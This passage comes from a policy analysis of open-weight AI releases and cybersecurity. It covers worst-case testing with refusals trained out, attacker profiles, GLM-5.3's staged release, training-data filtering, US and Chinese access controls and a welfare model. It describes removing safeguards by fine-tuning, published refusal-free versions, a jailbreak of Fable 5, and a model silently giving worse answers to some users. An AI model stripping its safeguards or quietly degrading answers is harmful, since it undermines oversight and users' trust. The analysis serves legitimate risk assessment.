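| Step | What the developer does | What still works once the weights are public | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
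| Worst-case testing | Modifies the model as a capable attacker would and measures what it can do | The results show defenders what to prepare for | Withdrawing the model after a bad result |
| Threshold | Decides in advance which results would stop the release | Stopping the next model | Stopping this one |
| Advance warning | Tells software maintainers about flaws the model found | Repairs that people have installed | Hiding the flaws nobody has repaired yet |
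| Staging | Offers hosted access first, then publishes the weights | Using what the early stages taught | Going back a stage |
| Documentation | Explains the model's abilities, limits and terms of use | Guiding honest users | Making anyone else follow the terms |
| Corrections | Publishes safer versions and warnings | Reaching users who want updates | Replacing an attacker's copy |
| Funding | Pays for all of the above | Paying for repairs and upkeep | Buying the weights back |

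### Testing for the worst use

OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, before releasing them in 2025. It delayed the release over safety concerns, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. OpenAI's researchers assumed that somebody would try to make the models more dangerous, so they did this themselves before the release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it to do biology tasks with a web browser and to solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

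The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that, on practical laboratory know-how, the larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model, and two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI decided the added risk was small enough and published the weights in August 2025.

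OpenAI was right to test gpt-oss with its refusals removed, because an attacker can remove them with a little work and only honest users will leave them in place. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its result is weak evidence of what people could do with the model using later training methods.

No test can prove a model safe, either. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger making this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. One reason is that an attacker can make more attempts than the developer did. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, a developer who makes 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 500 has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The developer has to decide how many attempts an attacker could make, which depends on who the attacker is.

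### Deciding which attacker to test for

Zhang wants developers to answer that question before they start testing. Zhang's paper describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Because the attributes can vary separately, the scheme can describe a small group of extremists with little money but a lot of knowledge and time.

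Developers' existing policies are much vaguer. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve companies and found that Magic, which makes AI coding tools, assumed an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, have disclosed very little of this kind, although they most need to get the answer right the first time.

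Profiles like these could also make a threshold for withholding weights specific enough to check. For instance, a developer might promise to keep a model's weights private if someone with $50,000 and a week, who can run the model but not retrain it, could use it to build an exploit for an up-to-date browser. GLM-5.3 might well have crossed that threshold, given Epoch AI's $1,000 Firefox exploits, but the developer would have to decide how much of Epoch AI's far more expensive preparation an attacker could skip.

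A good profile also has to account for help from strangers. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took the ability to alter a model's weights, the fourth of Zhang's five levels of skill with AI. But within days other people had published versions with the refusals removed, so anyone at the second level, able to run a model on their own machines, could use one. Testing a beginner with the original model would have missed this.

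Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 different profiles, so a developer could easily pick one that its model passes. It would be better for an outside body to choose the profile. Zhang does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how to stage a release. The scheme is still a proposal, and no developer has shown that it improves their decisions.

### Different terms for different models

*Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and republished in February 2026, proposes that developers stage releases by opening a model only as far as they can show to be safe. Most models would stay available to everyone. If a model crosses a danger threshold but would clearly help science, the developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets people who want to study its health data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. If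 none of these arrangements is safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

The vetted download is the most interesting of these options for security work because, unlike hosted access, it would let a company investigating a break-in use a strong model while keeping the evidence on its own machines. The proposal is meant for academic researchers, but a developer could extend it to incident responders. The weakness is that each recipient would hold a complete copy of the model, which can leak quickly, as Meta's LLaMA did.

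The report leaves the thresholds for the national AI safety institutes to set, working with specialists in fields such as biology. Its own example shows how hard that is. Two American bodies, the National Academies and the RAND Corporation, both concluded in 2025 that AI could not yet create a biological weapon without expert help. But RAND's assessment was far more urgent, partly because it studied general-purpose models while the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools. The two could reasonably have set different thresholds.

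A threshold also protects little if only some developers observe it. In 2025, Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people develop weapons. *Beyond the Binary* points out that DeepSeek soon released an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The paper also accepts that under its approach some models may eventually not qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

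### How Z.ai published GLM-5.3

Z.ai took several of the seven steps with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, offered it through its own services and held back the weights for about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese company that had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, unlike the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their strongest cyber models.

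Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so only the refusal training is part of the released weights. The company also promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. It can do that on its own service, but people who downloaded the weights have those functions too. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how they used or changed the model.

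Z.ai's warnings to maintainers did more lasting good. Z.ai and Chinese security teams used its models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. By the day of the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, about 2%, and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. It also started Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to a model.

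Two weeks is very little time for this compared with the customary 90 days, and some of these maintainers had probably heard about their flaws only recently. Once the weights were out, anyone could use the same model to search the same 269 projects for unrepaired flaws. Z.ai may have sent some reports months earlier, and it has not said how many flaws had patches by the end of August. A better rule would tie the release to the repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers have patched most of the serious flaws or 90 days have passed.

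The licence has one unusual condition. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, companies with revenue above $10 billion a year must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Everyone else can use, change and resell it almost freely. The condition could improve monitoring at the biggest cloud companies, where some misuse might otherwise go unnoticed, but it has no effect on criminals, who wouldn't ask for a review. *Beyond the Binary* gives an earlier example of how weak such terms are: researchers in China allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

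The condition doesn't cover GLM-5.3 Flash, the more popular version, which comes with the standard MIT licence and its permission for nearly any use. Flash has 321 billion parameters, and the full model has 753 billion. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model 94,000 times. Flash is also the version Anthropic used for its $20.40 exploit.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains how the company ran each benchmark, including which websites the model could reach. From those notes, noze worked out that the "two hours" in one hacking test was a figure adjusted for each model's speed, not elapsed time. However, the card contains no results from the two weeks of safety testing, which maintainers and security teams would have found more useful than another coding score.

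The card also lists 37 compressed versions of the model and three that people have trained further, which suggests how difficult corrections would be. If Z.ai found a serious fault and published new weights, the makers of those versions would have to remake them, and users would have to switch. Honest users can also create new faults by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose weakened its safeguards, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

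### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Removing dangerous texts from the training data should protect a model for longer than teaching it to refuse, because the model never learns from those texts.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biothreat texts, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much as for models protected by earlier methods applied after the main training.

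That is a much stronger barrier than refusals, but an attacker can get around it without further training. When the researchers put the missing information into a request, the filtered models could use it. Filtering may therefore do little to stop someone who already has the right documents or connects the model to a search engine. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, and a more capable one might work out some of what the filter removed.

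Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because the dangerous material is mixed up with ordinary programming. A note explaining that a program writes past the end of its memory can help a programmer fix the flaw or an attacker exploit it. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into networks without much loss, but removing everything that teaches a model how programs fail would also make it bad at fixing them.

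A model can also learn to hack by practising. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can have the model try thousands of times and reinforce the successful attempts, without using any text about hacking. In biology, checking the attempts would require a laboratory. Filtering can't stop someone with the weights and enough computing power from adding this kind of training later, as Z.ai did to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

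Z.ai said it had not expected GLM-5.3's cyber skill to grow so fast, but Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. If so, a developer that wants a less dangerous model can start by leaving out that training. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much cyber skill a model would still have without it.

Other Chinese developers have tried something similar. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for cyberattacks, so the companies may have had legal as well as safety reasons. Ding and Anderson don't describe the companies' methods or give test results. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them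 that removing offensive material from training was a good balance of "cost and effectiveness" but could not eliminate the risk.

These changes do not affect models that are already public. GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 are still available. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a September survey of open models, includes a preview of Hy4, and any offensive skill that model had will stay in circulation. The reductions will matter more if the next generation of open models would otherwise have been much better at attacking.

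### Whether a weaker attacker can be a good defender

A model with less offensive skill can still do routine defensive work, such as drafting patches and tightening settings. It will be worse at proving that a flaw is serious, and perhaps at analysing an intruder's tools. Those tasks matter most to researchers and incident responders, and a small water utility would lose little without them.

Z.ai's benchmark results suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills.

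| Model | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting them (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 |

Kimi K3 came within four points of Fable 5 at finding flaws but scored less than half as high at exploiting them. A model like that is a fairly good trade-off for defenders, because they can fix a flaw without knowing how to build a complete attack on it.

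The gap may not last. GLM-5.2 had a similar gap, which Z.ai narrowed with further training. Anyone else with enough money could do the same to any open model that is good at finding flaws. Leaving out offensive skill therefore protects well against people who use a model as released, but much less against states and companies that can train it further.

Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. That keeps attackers from modifying the full version, but it also means defenders can't run it on their own machines. Earlier Qwen models were among the most downloaded in the world, and businesses that built on them now have to use Alibaba's service for the newest one or choose another model.

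### Who would pay

Publishing weights brings in little money directly. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of use on the marketplace OpenRouter, at roughly six times the price of open ones. At those rates, open models would get about 4% of the revenue. That share goes to whichever company runs the model, which may not be its developer. These figures predate the strongest open models of 2026.

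Companies therefore publish models mostly to help sell something else. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run their own models, and cloud companies can rent out the machines to run them. *Beyond the Binary* adds that a company may want AI models to become cheap because that raises demand for its other products. These are good reasons to train and publish a model, but they give a company less reason to fund the maintainers of a small software library or to correct last year's model. A company can also stop publishing when its interests change.

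Governments and philanthropists have paid for some open models. Swiss public universities trained Apertus on a national supercomputer and released it in 2025 with details of its training data. That year the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to open models from Ai2, a non-profit institute started by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. None of these models was close to the frontier in cybersecurity, so they helped attackers little, but they also helped defenders much less than GLM-5.3 does.

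The public infrastructure that Tan and colleagues want for open models would help a small clinic or town council that lacks suitable computers. But an attacker can download a publicly funded model as easily as a commercial one, and public funding doesn't change what the model can do. A public body training an open model as capable as GLM-5.3 would need the same tests and thresholds as a company.

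A public funder has more freedom to act on a bad test result because it doesn't need the release to sell chips or cloud services. It can also require the neglected steps as a condition of funding. If each of the 2,436 flaws that Z.ai found took ten hours to check and repair, at $150 an hour, the work would cost about $3.7 million. That is a rough guess, but it is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model, and a funder could set the money aside for maintainers before training begins.

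## When governments decide which countries get access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai decided who could use their models, but governments can overrule such decisions. The US government did so in June 2026, and in October China proposed rules that would give its officials a say over which AI technology leaves the country.

### The June withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. On 12 June Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak for Fable 5.

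The Commerce Department's letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, required the company to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and the government gave no details of its security concern. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. The company therefore switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

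Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and that their contracts gave them no remedy. Some companies had built the models into their daily operations, which stopped mid-task. Customers who bought access through a large cloud platform lost it too, because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic itself.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Otherwise, the model was available only to approved US institutions. Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, with tighter safeguards.

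The United States already controlled chip exports, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who say the June directive was the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Until then, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers to consider whether they need ways to determine their users' nationality.

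Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a French one. If Anthropic had been able to apply the rule exactly, the American criminal would have kept his access, while a French hospital and some of the engineers who might have fixed the jailbreak would have lost theirs.

The withdrawal also shows why a hosted model is a weak basis for a shared international resource. Economists would call such a model a club good because users can be excluded, and people abroad can lose access even when the developer wants to serve them. Customers could still use older Claude models, other companies' models and any models they had downloaded, so they lost only Fable 5's advantage over the best of these. That loss might be small for a company that had already tested a replacement, but large for one responding to a break-in.

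### The American review framework

The June order explicitly did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration created one anyway. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

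The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary system of prior approval. This seems a fair description of what happened to the two companies. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but it had just seen the government use compulsory powers against a competitor.

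The administration finalised a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models in August and did not publish it. In mid-October it was still secret, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

Press reports suggest that the White House's voluntary vetting plan mostly exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption on 5 August, and クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) called it a strange place to draw the line. It is strange because the government can review a hosted model again after release and have it withdrawn, whereas reviewing open weights is useful only before publication. The exemption matters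 less for now because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which a voluntary American review would not reach. It would matter much more if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. Without the plan's text, outsiders cannot tell whether "lower-cost" would exclude such a model from the exemption.

The secrecy also favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration mostly left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

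The administration's AI accord is a separate agreement about how companies supervise their models. On 3 December officials met six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the deadlines announced that day concerned which countries or users may have access to a model.

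### China's draft export rules

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. They would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The ban would cover AI tools that generate malicious code and alter it to escape detection, if the tools meet certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. 谢 and 黄 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that the commerce ministry's spokesperson said such tools could endanger national security and humanity if non-state groups obtained them.

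AI-assisted searching for software flaws would need a licence but not be banned. The ministries are evidently trying to separate attack from defence, which is easier for a specialised hacking tool than for a general model. GLM-5.3 both finds and exploits flaws, and it is unclear which entry would apply to a future model like it.

Exporters would also need a licence for the weights of very large or highly ranked models. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would qualify by meeting any one of three thresholds: training with at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by 20 October. The largest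 had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters, while Z.ai had none that large. The top-ten rule could cover smaller models, especially since the draft names no ranking body and counts measures such as safety and number of requests.

The draft would not ban open weights. It exempts technology already in the public domain, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing restricted technology. A company might therefore have to apply for a licence before releasing a new open model. Approval should be almost immediate, but the government could later make it less automatic.

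| Activity | US directive of June 2026 | US review framework, as reported | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use a hosted model | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Review before release | Outside the controls |
| A company installs a model abroad | Licence needed for the same two models | Unclear | Licence needed above the thresholds |
| A company publishes new weights | Not an issue, since both models were hosted | Exempt, at least for lower-cost models | Licence above the thresholds, automatic in many cases |
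| People use weights already public | Not covered | Apparently exempt | Exempt |

In June the United States restricted the use of a service, while China's draft mainly restricts the transfer of the underlying technology. A country that depends on hosted American models and downloaded Chinese ones would be exposed to both kinds of restriction.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring exporters to register before transferring any of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk thinks the registration form's question about exports without a contract may refer to open releases. It also points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become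 final.

The draft treats biology more strictly and would ban exporting techniques for gain-of-function modification, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Officials can list such techniques by name, and few people abroad need them for protection. Neither is true of a general model's skill at finding software flaws.

### Options for countries without a frontier developer

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no other country could realistically keep up by training its own models. They expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a country with the money would still lack the leading companies' experience. They suggest that other countries combine several cheaper measures instead.

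| Option | What the country gains | Price or condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Published criteria, notice, exemptions for allies | Possibly limits on cooperation with a rival power | The other government can break its promise |
| Running models at home | Computers under the country's own law | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | It still needs a good model |
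| Open weights as a hedge | A model nobody abroad can switch off | Storage and enough chips | New versions may stop coming |
| Pooled regional capability | More computing power than it could afford alone | Shared decisions | Usually imported chips |

A guarantee of access would cost the least to set up and would keep the best models available. Woodward and Rogoyski want it to resemble agreements on energy supplies, with advance consultation and a remedy if the supplier cuts access. A producer may ask for concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, secured a large AI campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

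Allies may reasonably doubt such promises, because a government that can withdraw access in an emergency will find it hard to convince others that it never will. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Although Europe had been allied with the United States for decades, it paid for its own system, Galileo.

Running models domestically protects against some interruptions and keeps sensitive data in the country. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its largest AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. That gap doesn't matter if the aim is to run models for hospitals and ministries. But no amount of British computing power would have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic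 kept the weights.

Smaller countries can share the cost of computing capacity. The EU plans four or five centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and the UAE paid for a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Pooling gives each member more capacity, but both projects still depend on imported chips. In a database that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects involved a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

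### A better hedge with a less certain future

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that open weights are a more useful fallback than people commonly assume. When they wrote in August 2026, a country cut off from frontier models could already fall back on Kimi K3, a capable general model. The gap with frontier models was still large in cybersecurity, but much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, does not need the best model. GLM-5.3, released later that month, strengthens their case.

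They also think this hedge is more politically vulnerable than it looks. In July, press reports suggested the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to base safeguards on a model's capability, users and deployment rather than on whether it has been published. If the United States restricted what its allies could host, it might control both the hosted model a country uses and its fallback. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models, a possibility Woodward and Rogoyski raised two months before the October draft.

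They advise storing the weights locally rather than relying on a link to a download site, owning enough computers to run them, and rehearsing the switch. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so an agency that has only saved the file could not use it in an emergency. Even a prepared country would gradually fall behind if new releases stopped, because its stored model would not improve while attackers' models might.

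Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries with very little money spend it on basic security first. Installing updates and replacing default passwords protect a water system whether or not the US or Chinese government cuts off access to a model.

### Whether a state could restrict open weights at all

Before a model's weights are published, they are on one company's machines, and a government with authority over that company can require a licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control but did not cover open weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

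Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are the cloud companies that run very large models. The Little Tech Association observes that most people reach such models through these companies even when the weights are public, so a host can verify customers, keep logs and limit heavy use. A government can also forbid its own agencies and contractors from using a model. These measures would affect criminals who rent American servers, but not those who use their own machines or a less careful foreign host.

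A real ban would require far more. The United States would have to stop its own companies from publishing weights and persuade China to do the same, or users would download Chinese models. Download sites would have to remove existing copies, and the police would have to search private computers for the rest, which fit on a portable drive. If each of the roughly 441,000 early downloads of GLM-5.3 Flash produced one copy and a ban eliminated 99% of them, more than 4,000 would remain, and anyone who had one could copy it again. A state can therefore prevent or delay a model's publication, but it is unlikely to eliminate a model that people have already downloaded.

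In the United States, a publisher could also challenge a ban on free-speech grounds. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued the government for requiring a licence before he published the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

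These cases do not settle the matter for weights, because nobody writes or reads billions of weights the way people write and read source code. The government could argue that it is regulating what a file does, not what it expresses. A publisher could answer that researchers learn from weights by examining and changing them, and that requiring a licence gives officials power over scientific publication. A narrow rule for models that had failed a test for a specific, grave danger would probably stand a better chance in court than a general requirement for a licence to publish. Rules for hosting companies would be easier still to defend, because they would leave the weights available to study.

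### The encryption precedent

The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating securely. Encryption spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and companies complained that the controls hurt their business. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski draw the usual lesson that export controls work badly on software that people can copy for almost nothing.

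The comparison with encryption export controls holds for published weights and for the harm that controls do to defenders. American companies had sold weakened "export-grade" encryption abroad, and much software still supported it 15 years after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that forced connections to fall back on it. The restriction was meant for foreign adversaries, but it also made ordinary users less secure.

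But one skilled programmer could write a good encryption program, and any personal computer could run it. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, and the largest models need expensive machines to run. Governments have far more control over new frontier models than they ever had over new encryption programs, because there are only a few companies to supervise and most of the chips come from a small number of suppliers.

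Encryption and AI models also do different kinds of harm. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, and criminals use it to hide what they do. A model that writes exploits can help its user break into somebody else's system. The failure of encryption controls is good evidence that a state cannot contain published software, but it doesn't show that the state was wrong to want a delay. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that delay also matters to the country denied access, because losing access for months can do it real harm even if the controls eventually fail.

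### Who should hold the power to restrict

The Stimson Center warns that limits on access give a few companies and US agencies control over a technology everyone else will depend on. For example, Anthropic was able to decide, without asking anyone, that Fable 5 would silently give worse answers at launch to people whose requests looked like attempts to copy the model. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and reversed itself within two days, and on 11 June it began telling users when this happened.

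Government control has the same problem on a larger scale. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly favour friendly companies or demand particular political content as a condition of release. It notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. That fight does not prove that the June directive was retaliation, and the think tank accepts that the directive may have been legitimate. But nobody outside the government could tell whether it was, because the government published neither its criteria nor its evidence.

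Open weights spread power among users but do much less to spread the ability to make new models. Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, and users have no say in whether open releases continue. Alibaba, for example, kept its latest flagship Qwen model private.

States nevertheless have a duty to protect people from mass harm, including people who never agreed to bear the risk. This duty is strongest where one release could help someone start an epidemic, since neighbours cannot protect themselves by choosing a different model. It is a much weaker reason for broadly restricting the search for software flaws, because that may leave hospitals and utilities with flaws they could have repaired. The duty also includes paying for defence. The Stimson Center points out that the administration proposed cutting the US cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening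 control over models.

The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. This is better than June's unexplained letter, and it would still let the government act within hours. A court could examine secret evidence privately, and officials would have to justify keeping the restriction past its expiry date. But Congress and American courts answer to Americans, so a hospital in Kenya or a ministry in France would still need its own government to negotiate notice and an exemption, or a tested fallback in case negotiation fails.

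## A welfare model of the choice between restriction and release

Restricting an AI model delays both attackers and defenders, and whoever decides whether to restrict it has to weigh these effects against each other and against irreversible losses. Commey combines all three in one calculation in a 2026 preprint. The preprint has a single author and its numbers are illustrative assumptions, so it cannot settle whether a developer should openly release a particular model, but it helps show which facts each side's argument relies on.

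### Four policies and three groups

A laboratory has already trained a dual-use model and chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it hosts the model or vets the users. Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model immediately and publishes the weights after a set time. Under the other two, it publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

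Sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers don't look for one, but release increases their number.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Discount rate per year | 0.35 |
| $\lambda_S$, $\lambda_D$ | Yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers and defenders find a substitute | 0.95, 0.70 |
| $q_S$, $q_D$ | Capability each of them gains from the model | 1.10, 0.95 |
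| $\mu$ | Yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.50 |
| $\tau$ | Length of the defender-first window | Chosen, up to 2 years |
| $n$ | Reach among defenders | 0.18 control, 0.48 window, 1.00 open weights |
| $\eta$ | Extra protection from wide participation | 0.55 |
| $m$ | Yearly harm from opportunistic attackers | 0.62 with minimal restrictions, 0.025 under control |
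| $\delta$ | Share of that harm that safeguards on open weights deter | 0.62 |
| $f$ | Share of defenders' capability lost to those safeguards | 0.13 |
| $b$ | Other yearly benefits | 0.08 control, 0.17 window, 0.34 and 0.40 open weights |
| $I$ | One-time loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0 control, 0.38 and 0.52 open weights |

A policy's score, $W$, is its benefits minus its harm over all future time, with later years counting for less:

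$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b - H(t)\,]\,dt - I$$

The yearly harm $H(t)$ is opportunistic misuse plus the harm that sophisticated attackers do, which depends on the gap between their capability and the defenders':

$$\text{gap} = 0.05 + q_S X_S - (q_D + \eta n)\,X_D$$

$X_S$ and $X_D$ are each 0 until the corresponding group can use the model or a substitute, and 1 afterwards. A large gap does disproportionately more harm than a small one. The defender-first window also has a delay penalty of 0.10 per year.

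With $\rho$ at 0.35, harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today, and harm in ten years about 3%. That discount rate is steep for a decision whose main drawback is that it is permanent, though a model also becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

### Whom restriction delays

Commey assumes that a group has the same chance of finding a substitute each week, however long it has already searched. The average wait is then $1/\lambda$ years, about 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

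A group that finds a substitute at time $T$ can use it from then on. Discounted to the present, that access amounts to

$$\int_T^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{e^{-\rho T}}{\rho}$$

Since $T$ is uncertain, we need the average of $e^{-\rho T}$ over all possible waits:

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}$$

Putting the two together, a group's discounted access under restriction is

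$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda+\rho)}$$

This rises with $\lambda$, so restriction leaves sophisticated attackers with more access than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, these attackers get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of roughly two months.

This is the defenders' complaint in mathematical form. Immediate publication would give both groups $1/\rho$, or 2.86 years. Restriction takes 0.95 years from defenders and 0.77 from sophisticated attackers. It hurts defenders more, but their complaint is weaker than it sounds because restriction also delays the attackers a good deal.

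### What release adds after a year

We can also ask how much capability release adds to each group by a certain date. Under restriction, a group still has no substitute at time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Release gives it the model for certain, so the expected gain is

$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

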